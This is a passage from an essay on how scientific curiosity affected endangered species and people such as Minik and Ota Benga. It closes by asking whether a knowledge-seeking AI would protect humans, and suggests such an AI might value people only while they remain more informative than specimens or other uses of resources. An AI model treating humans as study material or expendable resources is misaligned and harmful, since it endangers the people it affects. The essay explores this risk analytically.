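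That January Lindy Lumsden, a bat specialist the government had hired to advise on captive breeding, recommended an emergency capture. She and a colleague predicted that the species would otherwise be extinct by June. The minister, Peter Garrett, consulted his scientific advisers, then recommended a trial on a similar bat and set up an expert group. By June the Australasian Bat Society was also warning that only immediate captive breeding could save the species, according to Mongabay's *Extinction of Christmas Island pipistrelle bat predicted in less than six months* (2009). On 28 June the expert group recommended capture, and the government agreed on 1 July.

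Eight scientists and a group of volunteers then spent four weeks on the island, according to Scientific American's *Last chance to save the Christmas Island bat fails*. They found only one bat. One of the party told the Wilderness Society (2018) that he had watched it through night-vision goggles as it flew towards the trap, turned and went over the net. Nobody has recorded the species since 26 August 2009.

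### Who was hesitating?

Martin and colleagues write that this bat "was monitored to extinction", but the people monitoring it had asked for a rescue three years earlier and had no power to order one. Lumsden coauthored the paper, so this is partly her side of the story, but the government's own documents confirm that she recommended the capture.

Those papers also show that scientists hesitated as well as officials. In 2006 the government's scientific committee on threatened species said radical steps such as captive breeding might become necessary, but wanted money to go first towards finding or stopping the cause of the decline. In January 2009 its chairman, Bob Beeton, called the proposed capture "highly experimental". The breeding programme would take ten years and cost an estimated A$4.9 million. He wondered whether it made sense to spend so much on one species when the whole island's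 wildlife was in trouble. Some committee members were unsure whether the bat was distinct from its relatives elsewhere.

Beeton's question about money was fair, since the island has more than 250 species that live nowhere else. Martin and colleagues accept that the government could have openly decided to let the bat go extinct and spend the money on other species. They object that it never made that decision and kept paying for research, which looked like action and postponed the choice.

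Research can therefore endanger an animal even when the researchers want to save it, because other people can use the research to put off a decision. The scientists on Christmas Island wanted the bats to live, but an observer who only wanted to know how a species dies out would have had good reason to keep counting the bats.

### When another year is worth it

There was some reason to wait, because nobody had kept this bat in captivity and practising on a more common species might have kept the captive pipistrelles alive. Lumsden thought keepers already knew enough, since they had looked after related bats for forty years. An example with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on.

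To rescue the species, biologists must catch enough bats to breed, and keepers must keep them alive. Suppose that if biologists act now, the chance of catching enough is 90% and the chance of keeping them alive is 50%, for a 45% chance of rescue overall. A year of practice would raise the chance of keeping them alive to 75%, but there would be fewer bats to catch by then.

| | Catching enough | Keeping them alive | Rescue |
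|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Wait a year, slow decline | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| Wait a year, fast decline | 20% | 75% | 15% |

The practice is worth the delay if the bats are declining slowly, but if they are declining fast, waiting cuts the chance of saving them by two-thirds. Acting now and waiting are equally good when the chance of catching enough bats next year is 60%, because 60% of 75% is 45%.

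A year spent studying the cause of the decline is harder to justify, because captive bats would be safe from rats, snakes and ants, whichever was to blame. The research justifies delaying capture only if it might make capture unnecessary. Suppose it has a 10% chance of finding a cause that people can fix in time. If it fails, biologists try to catch the bats a year late and without any practice. In the fast decline, that gives them a 20% × 50% = 10% chance. The total is 10% + (90% × 10%) = 19%, less than half the chance from acting now. The research would need about a 39% chance of success to be worth the delay, and several years of it had already failed.

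In early 2007 at least 500 bats were alive, so biologists could have caught fifty and gone on studying the rest, and keepers could have replaced any that died while they were learning to care for them. By 2009 every bat mattered, and the trial the minister wanted would have taken time the species did not have. Even so, Martin and colleagues admit that the pipistrelle might have died out whatever anyone did.

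### A parrot with a reserve

Martin and colleagues compare the bat with the orange-bellied parrot, which breeds in Tasmania and spends the winter on the Australian mainland. In March 2010 its recovery team concluded that the parrot would be extinct in the wild within three to five years. Within a day the team had started work on catching more young parrots for breeding. It caught two at first and another 21 the following season.

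Martin and colleagues attribute the difference to authority. The parrot's team included scientists and government staff, had worked together since the 1980s and could act on its own advice. The people who knew the bat best had to persuade a minister through several layers of officials. Martin and colleagues say that a Hawaiian songbird, the po'ouli, died out in much the same way. By the time the responsible agency decided to catch the survivors, only three were left.

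Leadership probably mattered, but the parrot's team also had a much easier decision. People had bred the parrot in captivity since 1986, so nobody could call the plan experimental. The team spent eleven months going through its data before it acted, more than twice as long as the government took to decide about the bat in 2009. It could take that long because it already had about 170 parrots in cages.

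## People treated as museum and zoo exhibits

People have sometimes been exhibits too, as David Ansell pointed out in his letter to the *Guardian*. In 1897 the explorer Robert Peary brought six Inuit from Greenland to the American Museum of Natural History in New York, and four of them died within eight months. In 1906 the Bronx Zoo showed a Congolese man, Ota Benga, in its monkey house. Humans might fare better than animals if a curious AI studied them, because they can object and explain what they want, unlike the penguins slowed by flipper bands or the Christmas Island bats that needed a minister to act sooner. But being able to speak helped Ota Benga and the Inuit much less than one might hope.

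### Six Inuit in New York

Franz Boas, a curator at the museum and later the most influential anthropologist in America, had asked Peary to bring back one Inuk. According to the PBS documentary *Minik* (2008), this person was supposed to help the museum document its collections and go home the next year. Boas wanted a visitor because a person can explain things, so in this case the ability to speak made people more attractive to study.

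Peary wanted money for his attempts to reach the North Pole. He went to north-west Greenland that summer to fetch a huge meteorite, which he planned to sell. He also took skeletons from Inuit graves, hoping the museum would buy them. He persuaded a hunter named Qisuk to come to New York with his son Minik, who was about seven. Another hunter, Nuktaq, brought his wife Atangana and their daughter Aviaq. The sixth was a young man named Uisaakassak. They came from a community of only 234 people.

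Minik later recalled that Peary had promised to bring the two hunters home within a year, with guns, metal, wood and presents. They agreed to go but could not have known what they were agreeing to, and neither came back alive.

The ship docked on 30 September 1897, and 20,000 people visited it in two days to see the meteorite and the Inuit. The news stunned Boas, who had made his request two years earlier and forgotten it. The museum's building superintendent, William Wallace, found space for the six in the basement. Crowds gathered outside, but the museum did not put the Inuit on display. Within weeks they had bad colds. Boas wrote to Peary for advice and got no answer, because Peary was on his way to lecture in Europe. Boas told a friend, "I feel a stone around my heart." He tried to send the Inuit home but could arrange passage only as far as Labrador, and he decided leaving them there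 would be a mistake.

After six weeks in Bellevue Hospital, the Inuit were well enough for the anthropologists to study them. Many anthropologists then believed in a racial ladder with white people at the top, and Boas hoped measurements of the Inuit would help discredit this idea. In January 1898 the Inuit fell ill again. Qisuk died on 17 February. Hrdlička gave the cause as tuberculosis in *An Eskimo Brain*. Atangana died a few weeks later, Nuktaq on 14 May and Aviaq ten days after him. Uisaakassak went home with Peary that summer. Minik stayed with Wallace and his wife, who brought him up.

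### A burial without a body

Bellevue kept Qisuk's brain and organs, and the museum took his skeleton. To convince Minik that his father had a grave, museum staff wrapped a log in cloth and attached a mask to one end. At dusk they laid it on the museum grounds and piled stones over it while the boy stood sobbing. "The thing worked well," Wallace later wrote in an account that the historian Kenn Harper quotes in *Taissumani, July 20*.

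Boas said they had staged the burial to spare Minik the pain of knowing that his father's skeleton was on a shelf with the other specimens. According to Times Higher Education, another reason was that Alfred Kroeber, a student of Boas, had reported that the other Inuit would have to kill Minik unless he could tell them he had seen the burial. The Inuit had no such custom. The anthropologists seriously misunderstood this even though they could have asked Nuktaq and Atangana, who were still alive and knew how their people buried the dead.

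Neither reason explains why the museum buried a log. A real burial would have comforted Minik and fit the imaginary custom just as well, but the museum would have lost a skeleton. Boas did not keep it to make money or entertain anyone, and he opposed the racial beliefs of his time. The deaths upset him. The anthropologist Ira Jacknis told PBS that Boas thought some good could still come of them if scientists learned from the bones. When Nuktaq and Aviaq died, Boas told Wallace to send their bodies to New York too. Boas meant well, and his motive was about as close to pure scientific interest as any in the human cases, but it still led him to deceive a child.

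The anthropologists did learn from the Inuit. One of Boas's assistants took notes while Nuktaq mourned his wife, and the museum published Kroeber's 63-page study, *The Eskimo of Smith Sound* (1900). Hrdlička attended Qisuk's autopsy and described his brain. Spitzka's *Contributions to the encephalic anatomy of the races* (1902) described the brains of three more people from the same part of Greenland, probably Atangana, Nuktaq and Aviaq.

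### Minik's campaign

Minik discovered the truth in 1906 or 1907. By then he was in his teens and could object in English. He asked for his father's bones, and the museum refused. A New Yorker named Chester Beecroft took his case to President Theodore Roosevelt without success. In 1908 Wallace asked Peary to take Minik back to Greenland. Peary replied that his ship would be too crowded and offered to send Minik a kayak or a sledge instead.

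Bad publicity did more than Minik's requests to get him passage home. In 1909 he set out for the north with five dollars, and newspapers printed a despairing letter he had sent to Beecroft. Peary's wife feared for her husband's reputation, and she and his supporters found Minik a place on a supply ship, but first they made him sign an agreement never to return to the United States. He had forgotten his own language and had to relearn it, and he also had to learn to hunt. He returned to America anyway in 1916 and died there two years later in the influenza epidemic.

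The bones stayed in the museum until 1993. A 1990 federal law made museums return Native American remains to tribes with a valid claim, but it did not cover Greenlanders. In *Taissumani, August 3*, Harper writes that the museum returned the bones because it was embarrassed, first by his 1986 book about Minik and then by front-page newspaper articles in 1992. He is describing the effect of his own work, but he is probably right, because the museum had no legal duty to act and had kept the bones for most of a century. On 1 August 1993, people in the Greenlandic town of Qaanaaq buried Qisuk, Nuktaq, Atangana and Aviaq in a common grave.

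Edmund Carpenter, who represented the museum at the graveside, said that the four had contributed to a "grand pursuit of knowledge". He later argued that what Boas learned from them had helped him challenge racism. Harper objects that this treats the deaths as justified by their results. Those results are also doubtful. Boas did much to discredit the racial ladder, but measuring six people can only have contributed a little, and he could have taken the measurements without keeping any skeletons.

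### Ota Benga in the monkey house

Ota Benga was one of the Mbuti, a very short people who live in the forests of central Africa. Soldiers paid by the Belgians killed his wife and children, and he was living as a slave when Samuel Verner, an American who had gone to Africa as a missionary, bought him for salt and cloth. Verner was recruiting Africans for the anthropology department of the 1904 World's Fair in St. Louis. One of Ota Benga's companions complained to a reporter there: "The Americans treat us as they do our pet monkey." American Heritage's *The Man in the Zoo* recounts that when the men took shelter from the autumn cold in their huts, visitors threw bricks through the windows to drive them out.

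Verner took the group back to the Congo, and in 1906 he returned to New York with Ota Benga. American Heritage reports that Ota Benga insisted on coming, but it does so in a review of a book cowritten by Verner's grandson. Pamela Newkirk, who also wrote a book about Ota Benga, recalls in *Archival Interventions* that she doubted the men's supposed friendship. It is hard to say how freely Ota Benga chose, since he had no family left to go home to and Verner had once bought him.

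Verner first lodged Ota Benga at the American Museum of Natural History, less than ten years after the Inuit had died in its care. According to Readex, a publisher of historical newspapers, he grew frustrated at being kept indoors. At a private function he threw a chair at the philanthropist Florence Guggenheim instead of fetching it for her, and the museum asked Verner to find him somewhere else to stay.

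Verner was in debt. He sold his animals to the Bronx Zoo and arranged for Ota Benga to stay there too. At first Ota Benga wore ordinary clothes, helped feed the primates and went where he liked. Then the zoo's director, William Hornaday, who had shot bison for the Smithsonian before he campaigned to save them, noticed how much attention Ota Benga was attracting.

The zoo began showing him in a cage in the second week of September 1906. A sign listed his age, height and weight and said he would be "exhibited each afternoon during September". On Sunday 9 September, keepers put an orangutan in with him. The New York Times' *Man and Monkey Show Disapproved by Clergy* (1906) reported that 300 to 500 people were nearly always in front of the cage, many roaring with laughter.

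The sign reads like a specimen label, and the American Museum has a plaster cast bust of Ota Benga, so somebody took a scientific interest in his body. But Hornaday did not claim the zoo was studying him. He told the *Times* that European zoos often exhibited people, "sometimes to recoup their finances", and that Ota Benga seemed happy. Showmanship and Verner's debts explain most of what happened, and racial belief made it acceptable to the people in charge. Hornaday said that Madison Grant, the secretary of the society that ran the zoo, was present when he made the arrangement with Verner. Grant later wrote *The Passing of the Great Race* and helped found the American Eugenics Society. The case is therefore weak evidence about how curious scientists behave, but a good test of whether being able to speak protects people.

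### The ministers' protest

Black clergymen got Ota Benga released. Dr Gilbert of Mount Olivet Baptist Church had already decided that he and other pastors would demand Benga's release from the cage when Robert MacArthur, a white Baptist minister, offered to help start a protest. James Gordon, who chaired a conference of Black Baptist ministers, said that their race was "depressed enough without exhibiting one of us with the apes". Gordon also complained that the exhibit promoted Darwin's theory of evolution, which he considered un-Christian. He was mistaken about evolution, but he understood much better than Hornaday why it was wrong to cage Benga.

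Hornaday responded by letting Ota Benga walk around the grounds, where crowds followed him, poked him in the ribs and tripped him up. When keepers sprayed him with a hose, he went for one of them with a knife. American Heritage concludes that Hornaday gave him up because he had become more trouble than he was worth. On 28 September, Ota Benga moved to an orphanage that Gordon ran in Brooklyn.

Verner told the staff there that Ota Benga was glad to be among Black people and out of reach of "the witchcraft of the white man", according to The New York Times' *Colored Orphan Home Gets the Pigmy* (1906). Ota Benga may have said this, but the staff had to take Verner's word for it. Another man claimed to have talked with Ota Benga in a southern African language, but Verner thought he was mistaken. Ota Benga had picked up some English, but New Yorkers still knew his views largely through Verner,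 who had brought him there. He moved to Lynchburg, Virginia, in 1910 and killed himself in 1916. The zoo's owner, the Wildlife Conservation Society, apologised in 2020, when its president published *Understanding Our History*.

Ota Benga left the zoo within three weeks, while Minik's request took more than eighty years to succeed, even though Minik put his case far more clearly. Gordon and his colleagues had congregations, access to newspapers and somewhere for Ota Benga to live, and Hornaday could end the trouble and lose nothing by letting him go. Minik had one or two friends, and he was asking for bones the museum wanted to keep. In both cases the pressure came from outside science. Boas had at least tried to get the Inuit home while they were alive, but he did not give up their bones.

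### Consent

The main safeguard today is that researchers must ask for people's consent. In 1947, judges who had tried Nazi doctors at Nuremberg wrote a code that made voluntary consent the first condition of experimenting on a person. Since 1974, US law has also required institutions with federal funding for such research to have a board review it in advance.

Someone who wanted only knowledge would have one reason to ask permission, since people tell more to those they trust. Minik remembered that when Peary's ship appeared, the men hid their furs and ivory so that the visitors could not steal them. But this reason applies only to what people can withhold. Boas needed Nuktaq's cooperation to learn about Inuit customs, but not to measure his skeleton.

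Since 2024, federal rules have required museums to get consent from Native American tribes before displaying or studying their remains and artefacts, The Art Newspaper (2024) reports. Sean Decatur, president of the American Museum of Natural History, wrote in *Human Remains Stewardship* (2023) that the museum held the skeletons of about 12,000 people, and that only a few, who had left their bodies to medical schools, had agreed to be there. The museum goes further than these rules. It no longer collects human remains, has committed to taking them off display, and allows research on them only if the community consents and the work does no damage.

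Returning them is slow. The museum completed five repatriations in 2025 and three more in the first half of 2026, according to Decatur's *July 2026 Update from the President*. That summer its staff began contacting 150 tribes about hair clippings that collectors had gathered from more than 2,700 Native Americans for the 1893 Chicago World's Fair.

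## What decided whether interest harmed or protected

Scientists have described about two million species, and in most cases their interest has neither endangered the species nor saved it. Collectors have helped wipe out a few small populations, and conservationists have probably prevented a few dozen extinctions of birds and mammals since 1993. The worst harm usually came from people who could get what they wanted from a dead animal. Every clear rescue depended on people who wanted the species to survive, so it is hard to find a case where curiosity alone saved a species.

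### A quarrel over specimens

In April 2014 Ben Minteer, an environmental ethicist at Arizona State University, and three colleagues argued in *Science* that collecting could still wipe out small populations. They were writing about *voucher specimens*, animals kept in museums, usually dead, as proof that a species exists or lives in a certain place. They worried most about species once thought extinct, because someone who rediscovers one wants proof and may have to take it from the last few animals. Arizona State University's *ASU researchers urge use of alternative ID methods for endangered species* reports that they recommended photographs, recordings of calls, and DNA from skin or mouth swabs. "There is no need to collect by default," said Robert Puschendorf, one of the four.

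Their examples included the great auk and a small owl from Socorro, a Mexican island in the Pacific. According to The American Scholar's *When to Say No*, collectors took some of these owls on every visit, and the last record of a live one is from 1932.

The next month the fish biologist Luiz Rocha and more than a hundred co-signers replied in *Science* that collecting had rarely mattered to a species' survival. The history of the great auk partly supports both sides. Hunters who wanted food and feathers killed nearly all the birds, but collectors paid for the hunts at the last Icelandic colony.

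Minteer complained to The American Scholar that many critics thought he wanted to stop all collecting. He was writing only about small, vulnerable populations whose size nobody had reliably estimated. Some of his opponents would also avoid killing such animals. A post on the University of Alaska Museum's *reaffirming the specimen gold standard* accepts that biologists should sample the rarest animals without killing them. It adds that most species are not that rare, and that scientists hardly ever collect the ones that are.

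So the two sides would probably treat the last dozen frogs in a valley the same way. They disagree about how often collectors encounter populations that small, and a collector may not know when he has. Rollo Beck thought the Guadalupe caracaras were abundant, so a rule that protected only the rarest birds would have given him no reason to spare them. Minteer's version would have applied to him because nobody had counted the birds.

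Scientists also still collect some animals that they know are endangered. *On specimen killing in the era of conservation crisis* (Waeber, Gardner and colleagues, 2017) reports that scientists took three specimens of a Malagasy mongoose in 2002 and 2004, though it had been officially listed as endangered since 1996. Taking three animals may not have mattered, but the example suggests that the safeguards don't always work.

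The Grand Cayman thrush, which lived on a single Caribbean island, is another disputed case. Ornithologists described it in 1886 and last saw it in 1938. Collectors shot thrushes on several visits in between, but islanders were also clearing the woods where the birds lived, and hurricanes may have killed some of the last ones. Nobody counted the birds, so any estimate of how much collecting contributed to their extinction is a guess.

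### Where collecting ranks among the causes of extinction

Birds have the best extinction records. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* (Szabo, Khwaja and colleagues, 2012) lists 279 birds that have died out since 1500, about half of them full species and the rest subspecies, or regional forms. Introduced species such as rats and cats contributed to 58% of the species extinctions, hunting to 52% and farming to 15%. The figures add up to more than 100% because many extinctions had several causes.

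Szabo and colleagues give no separate figure for scientific collecting. The standard classification of threats counts killing for research as hunting, so the 52% may include some of it. Most of that hunting had other purposes, though. People ate the larger birds, and caught colourful ones for their feathers or to keep as pets.

The method also understates how much collectors sometimes mattered. Szabo and colleagues counted a cause only if it was responsible for at least a tenth of a species' decline. The great auk's collectors would not count by that standard, since they took perhaps a hundred birds out of a population of millions. The threshold is sensible for explaining how a common bird became rare, but it can leave out the people who killed the last ones.

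A newer study by Kristen Saban and John Wiens of the University of Arizona looked at 912 plant and animal species that died out in the past 500 years. The most common cause of extinction was introduced species on islands and habitat loss on continents, according to Stolte (2025), *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*.

Museum records suggest how many animals scientists have taken. Waeber and colleagues traced 11,666 specimens of birds and 15,364 of mammals found only in Madagascar, all collected between 1820 and 2010. The birds average about 66 specimens per species or subspecies over those 190 years, and few populations would have trouble replacing that many. But the collecting came in bursts, with one big expedition between 1929 and 1931 and another rise after 1990. The totals also can't show how collecting affected any one population, because nobody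 knows how many animals were there at the time.

According to the same records, collectors killed about 1,750 of the island's perching birds, the group that includes songbirds, between 1990 and 2016, and zoologists described only two new kinds. The bodies did help geneticists work out how the known birds were related. Collecting tenrecs, small mammals that look like shrews or hedgehogs, led to more new kinds per animal killed. Collectors killed about 4,700 tenrecs, and zoologists described nine new kinds. Waeber and colleagues conclude that killing animals in well-known groups just to enrich collections is now obsolete.

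Collecting has also become less common almost everywhere. In *Global sampling decline erodes science potential of natural history collections*, Forbes, Young and Thrall (2025) analysed more than 150 million museum records. In the 2010s, collectors took 47% fewer vertebrates a year than in the mid-1960s and 43% fewer plants than in the early 1980s. Collecting of insects and their relatives fell 27% from a peak around 2010. Some recent specimens are not in the databases yet, but Forbes and colleagues estimated that most of the decline would remain after counting those likely to be added by 2033.

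Even at the peak, the databases record only about 390,000 vertebrates collected a year, or fewer than six for each of the roughly 70,000 known species. Rocha's side is probably right that collecting has been a minor threat to most species. Minteer's side is right that a low average does not rule out harm to the exceptions. Collecting six animals a year would make no difference to a common mouse species, but it would have taken all of Beck's eleven caracaras in two years.

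### How many extinctions people have prevented

In *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?*, Bolam, Mair and colleagues (2021) tried to count the species that conservation had saved. They started with birds and mammals that had been close to extinction at some point since 1993, and kept those that still faced threats and had received help. About fifty experts then estimated the chance that each species would have died out in the wild by 2020 if all help had stopped in 1993. The experts answered anonymously, discussed their answers on conference calls and could then change them.

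By this count, conservation saved 21 to 32 bird species and 7 to 16 mammal species. The lower figures include only species whose chance of dying out without conservation was at least 90% by the experts' middle estimate, plus those that survived only in captivity. The higher figures include every species that the experts thought would more likely than not have died out. Over the same period, 15 bird and mammal species died out or almost certainly did. Without conservation the total would have been 43 to 63, about three or four times as many.

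These are judgements by experts who were all coauthors of the paper, many of them from conservation organisations, so they may have given their profession too much credit. But they also assumed that conservation had saved none of the hundreds of species they left off the shortlist, which probably makes the count too low. The California condor was among the birds they felt surest about.

*The positive impact of conservation action* (Langhammer, Bull and colleagues, 2024) combined 186 studies that compared a conservation measure with doing nothing, to estimate how often conservation works. Many of the studies measured several things, such as the numbers of different species, so there were 665 comparisons in all.

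| Result compared with doing nothing | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Better, and nature improved or held steady | 45.4% |
| Better, but nature still declined | 20.6% |
| No difference | 1.8% |
| Worse, though nature still improved | 11.6% |
| Worse, and nature declined | 20.6% |

Conservation helped in two-thirds of the comparisons. In the remaining third, people trying to help did no good or made things worse. In the United States, for instance, herbicide meant for invasive plants also harmed native wildflowers. In India, pulling up an invasive alga spread it to new places.

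Neither study isolates the effect of scientific interest. Bolam and colleagues estimated what would happen if all conservation stopped, including the use of guards, laws and rat poison, and a government can use any of these without being curious about the animal. Langhammer and colleagues found only five suitable studies of captive breeding, the method that saved the condor. Both are evidence of what people achieve when they want to protect nature, whether or not they also want to understand it.

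### What old eggs revealed

Collections have sometimes helped species in ways nobody planned. In the 1960s peregrine falcons were disappearing from much of Britain, and people kept finding broken eggs in the nests. The ecologist Derek Ratcliffe compared eggshells that collectors had taken over decades. In 1967 he reported that the shells had suddenly become lighter in the late 1940s, soon after farmers began using the insecticide DDT. Thinner shells broke under the parents' weight. The finding helped persuade governments to restrict DDT, and peregrines recovered.

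Collectors had taken these eggs because they wanted them, and some had robbed the same cliffs every spring. Ratcliffe could date the change only because they had collected both before and after DDT came into use. Rohwer, Rohwer and Dillman (2022) use this case in *Declining growth of natural history collections fails future generations* to argue that museums should collect more. They also cite the seabirds that Beck collected in 1907, seven years after he shot the caracaras. A century later, researchers used those specimens to study how the sea had changed.

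Rohwer and colleagues argue that nobody can know what future scientists will want to ask. Scientists can use a blood sample or a photograph to answer the question they had in mind, but a whole body may let them answer others later. This is a good reason to keep collecting common animals. The argument has no obvious limit, though, because any animal might prove useful one day, and the rarest might be the most useful.

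The benefit also depends on the species surviving long enough to receive it. There were still peregrines to save when Ratcliffe weighed the shells. Geneticists have learned a good deal from great auk skins, but only after the species was extinct.

### Why famous cases mislead

Historians' preference for dramatic cases can badly mislead readers about the odds. Suppose that scientists studied 10,000 species, destroyed ten of them, saved thirty and had no effect on the rest. If historians wrote about all ten disasters but only ten of the rescues, readers might think that study is as likely to destroy a species as to save it. In fact, study would have saved three times as many species as it destroyed, and only one in a thousand of the species studied would have been destroyed.

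Scientists also tend to become interested in a species because it is dying out. The Smithsonian sent Hornaday to Montana when it learned how few bison remained. So interest and extinction will often occur together even where the interest did no harm, just as doctors often visit people who are about to die.

Uneven records add to the problem. Collectors are easier to blame than people who shot condors for fun, because museums labelled the collectors' specimens. Conservation programmes also keep good records, and they have a reason to publicise their successes when raising money.

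*Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves* estimates that people have driven 1,300 to 1,500 bird species extinct since the late Ice Age, and that scientists have found no trace of 55% of them. Nobody sought these untraced birds for collections or tried to breed them in zoos. They are the best evidence that a species is not safe just because nobody finds it interesting, but a list of species that scientists cared about leaves them all out.

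### The eight cases side by side

Several of the eight cases involve more than one species, and interest in the condor had opposite effects in different periods.

| Case | What the interested people wanted | Main cause of decline | Effect of their interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great auk | Skins and eggs | Hunting for food and feathers | Destroyed the last colony in Iceland |
| Elephant seal, 1892 | Specimens | Hunting for oil | Killed perhaps a quarter of the survivors |
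| Guadalupe caracara | Specimens | Goat herders, then collectors | Hastened extinction |
| Bison | Specimens, later new herds | Hide hunting | Killed 25, later helped the recovery |
| Mountain gorilla | Specimens, later behaviour | Poaching and lost forest | Helped the watched groups grow |
| Roti turtle | A scientific description | Pet trade | Made the turtle far more valuable |
| Large blue butterfly | The reason for its decline | Lost habitat and long grass | Made its return possible |
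| Condor, to 1910 | Skins and eggs | Shooting, poison and collecting | Added to the decline |
| Condor, since 1980 | A way to save it | Lead poisoning | Saved the species |
| King penguin | Long-term records | Not in danger | Shortened the lives of banded birds |
| Mallorcan toad | More toads | Probably introduced snakes and frogs | Created new populations, infected a few |
| Christmas Island bat | The reason for its decline | Unknown | Gave officials a reason to wait |
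| Inuit in New York | Customs, measurements, skeletons | Disease | Four died, and the museum kept their bones |

The conditions differed as follows. Some of the entries are judgements, especially those on rivalry and on what a gentler method would have cost.

| Case | Would a dead one do? | Number left known? | Rivals | Cost of a gentler method | Outside rules | Other values at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
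| Great auk | Yes | No | Many buyers | Unknown, as nobody kept a flock | None | Hunters' profit |
| Elephant seal, 1892 | Yes | No, guessed too low | Other museums | Another voyage | None | Some regret |
| Guadalupe caracara | Yes | No, guessed too high | Other collectors | A longer stay | None | Collectors' profit |
| Bison | Yes | Roughly | Hide and trophy hunters | Catching them alive | Few | National pride, ranchers' profit |
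| Mountain gorilla | Yes in 1921, no since 1967 | Yes, from censuses | Few | High, for guards and vets | National parks | Affection, tourist income |
| Roti turtle | Yes, for a description | No | Pet dealers | Low, a delay in publishing | Lapsed with the new name | Concern for the turtle |
| Large blue butterfly | No | Yes | Few by the 1970s | Low, mostly fieldwork | Reserves | Wish to save it |
| Condor, to 1910 | Yes | No | Egg and skin collectors | Low, watching nests | Weak | Little concern |
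| Condor, since 1980 | No | Yes, every bird | None | No gentler plan looked safe | Agencies and courts | Wish to save it |
| King penguin | No | Not in danger | None | About €30,000 a colony | Did not stop banding | Some concern |
| Mallorcan toad | No | Roughly | None | A separate building | No test for the fungus yet | Wish to save it |
| Christmas Island bat | No | Roughly | None | A$4.9 million for breeding | Needed a minister's approval | Wish to save it |
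| Inuit in New York | For some purposes | Yes | Few | Low, a real burial | None | Boas's sympathy |

### A dead animal or a living one

Whether people needed the animal alive separates the harmful cases from the protective ones better than most other conditions. People who bought great auks, caracaras and early condors were satisfied with dead animals, and each purchase left the species worse off. Scientists who studied gorillas after 1967, or the large blue in the 1970s, needed living animals because they wanted to know how the animals behaved or what was killing them.

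The condor is a good test because the species is the same in both periods. Egg collectors around 1900 wanted only the shells, while the biologists who took eggs in the 1980s needed them to hatch. But much else had changed by then, including the law and public opinion, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference was due to what the scientists needed.

A scientist who needs an animal alive has a reason not to kill it, but not always a reason to help it. The experts who first traced large blue caterpillars to ant nests studied living insects, but the species kept declining. Biologists who banded penguins needed them alive for decades, but the bands shortened the birds' lives. Observers monitored the bats of Christmas Island until the last one disappeared.

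Scientists can also want both. Franz Boas needed living Inuit to explain their customs, but once they had died he wanted their skeletons too.

### People who wanted the species to survive

In every clear rescue, somebody wanted the species to survive and was willing to spend money or effort on it. The Nature Conservancy hired Jeremy Thomas because it wanted to keep the large blue. Dian Fossey paid for patrols because she loved the gorillas. The condor's rescuers and the people who sued them both wanted condors to live.

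These people also needed living animals, so the cases cannot show which condition mattered more. Thirteen rows are also too few to separate six conditions statistically. The early work on the large blue butterfly and some of the research on banded penguins come closest to curiosity about living animals without much wish to preserve them. The butterfly gained nothing at the time, and the penguins suffered some harm until researchers found that the bands were spoiling their results. This is weak evidence that curiosity alone tends to leave a species neither much better nor much worse off.

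Curiosity often came before protection. Alfred Newton, Charles Townsend, William Hornaday, Carl Akeley and Fossey all set out to collect or study an animal and later tried to protect it. But people who change their minds make good subjects for biographies, and many collectors never changed theirs. In 1891 Newton warned the banker Walter Rothschild that the men he employed would "answer admirably the purpose of stocking a Museum" but that "they unstock the world". Rothschild later acquired most of Beck's caracaras and eventually owned 280,000 bird skins.

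Good intentions are not enough either. Anders Rhodin did not want anyone to empty Roti's lakes of turtles, and the scientists on Christmas Island had asked for a rescue three years before the last bat vanished. The comparisons also suggest this, since conservation did no good in a third of them.

### Numbers, rivals and rules

A count of the remaining animals helps a species only if the person who has it wants the species to last. Thomas worked out from his counts that the last site was too small, and the managers enlarged it. But Hornaday had a fair idea how many bison were in the badlands, and it made him want to take more of them. Beck is the one collector whom a good count might have stopped, and even that is uncertain, since Townsend and A. W. Anthony shot seven seals they believed were among the last.

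Rivals made restraint look pointless, because anyone who spared a great auk or a bison could expect somebody else to take it. This reasoning lasted well into the twentieth century. *A Conservation Ethic and the Collecting of Animals* (Ikin, 2011) quotes J. W. Evans, director of the Australian Museum, who in 1963 urged museums to collect from threatened areas "while there is yet time". Newton had used almost the same words a century earlier, but about saving species. Evans had a better excuse than Hornaday, because bulldozers were destroying whole forests and sparing a few specimens would not have changed that. But he was still planning for the loss of the animals. By 1991 the museum described its research as a way to find out which species survived and where.

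Rules helped when they matched the cause of the decline. Elephant seals were declining because people killed them, so the herd grew after Mexico banned the killing. Nature reserves kept collectors away from the large blue butterfly, but its problem was long grass. Saving the bat required a quick decision, and the need for official approval delayed that decision. Museums have also written their own rules. Ikin reports that the Australian Museum's policy forbids collecting that would harm the survival of any local or regional wildlife. Staff can follow this policy only if they know how much wildlife there is.

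The cost of gentler methods mainly affects how long harm lasts. Flipper bands were far cheaper than antennas, and some teams went on banding penguins for years after others had stopped. When gentle methods become cheap and answer the question just as well, scientists adopt them. Waeber and colleagues list 21 lemurs that zoologists have described since 2005 without killing an animal or taking one from the wild. The zoologists used ear clips, blood, hair, photographs and recordings. They had a special reason to switch, because many nocturnal lemurs look so alike that a skin is little use for telling them apart.

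### Cases that do not fit

The elephant seal faced almost every condition that should have led to extinction, but most of the remaining seals were at sea, beyond the collectors' reach, while the caracaras had no such refuge. The number of survivors that collectors could reach seems to have mattered at least as much as their intentions, which would explain why so many of the losses were on small islands.

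Gentle, well-meaning science can still do harm. Rhodin was restrained in his own work on the Roti turtle, but he could not control what other people did with his findings.

Bison are a difficult case for the opposite reason. Hornaday killed most of a herd for specimens, yet he later did more than most people to bring bison back. By then his specimens were already in Washington, and he had nothing to gain from shooting another.

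## Whether an AI that seeks knowledge would protect humans

William Hornaday, Franz Boas and the other scientists had consciences, employers and rivals as well as curiosity, so their cases cannot show what curiosity would do by itself. Computer scientists can study curiosity alone, in mathematics and in video games, because they can design a machine with no other goal. What the machine does depends a good deal on how they define curiosity. Under the best definitions, a patient machine has a reason not to destroy something it can still learn from. But that reason weakens as the machine learns, and it protects people only if the machine can learn more from living people than from specimens, records or other uses of the same resources.

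### Three ways to reward a machine for learning

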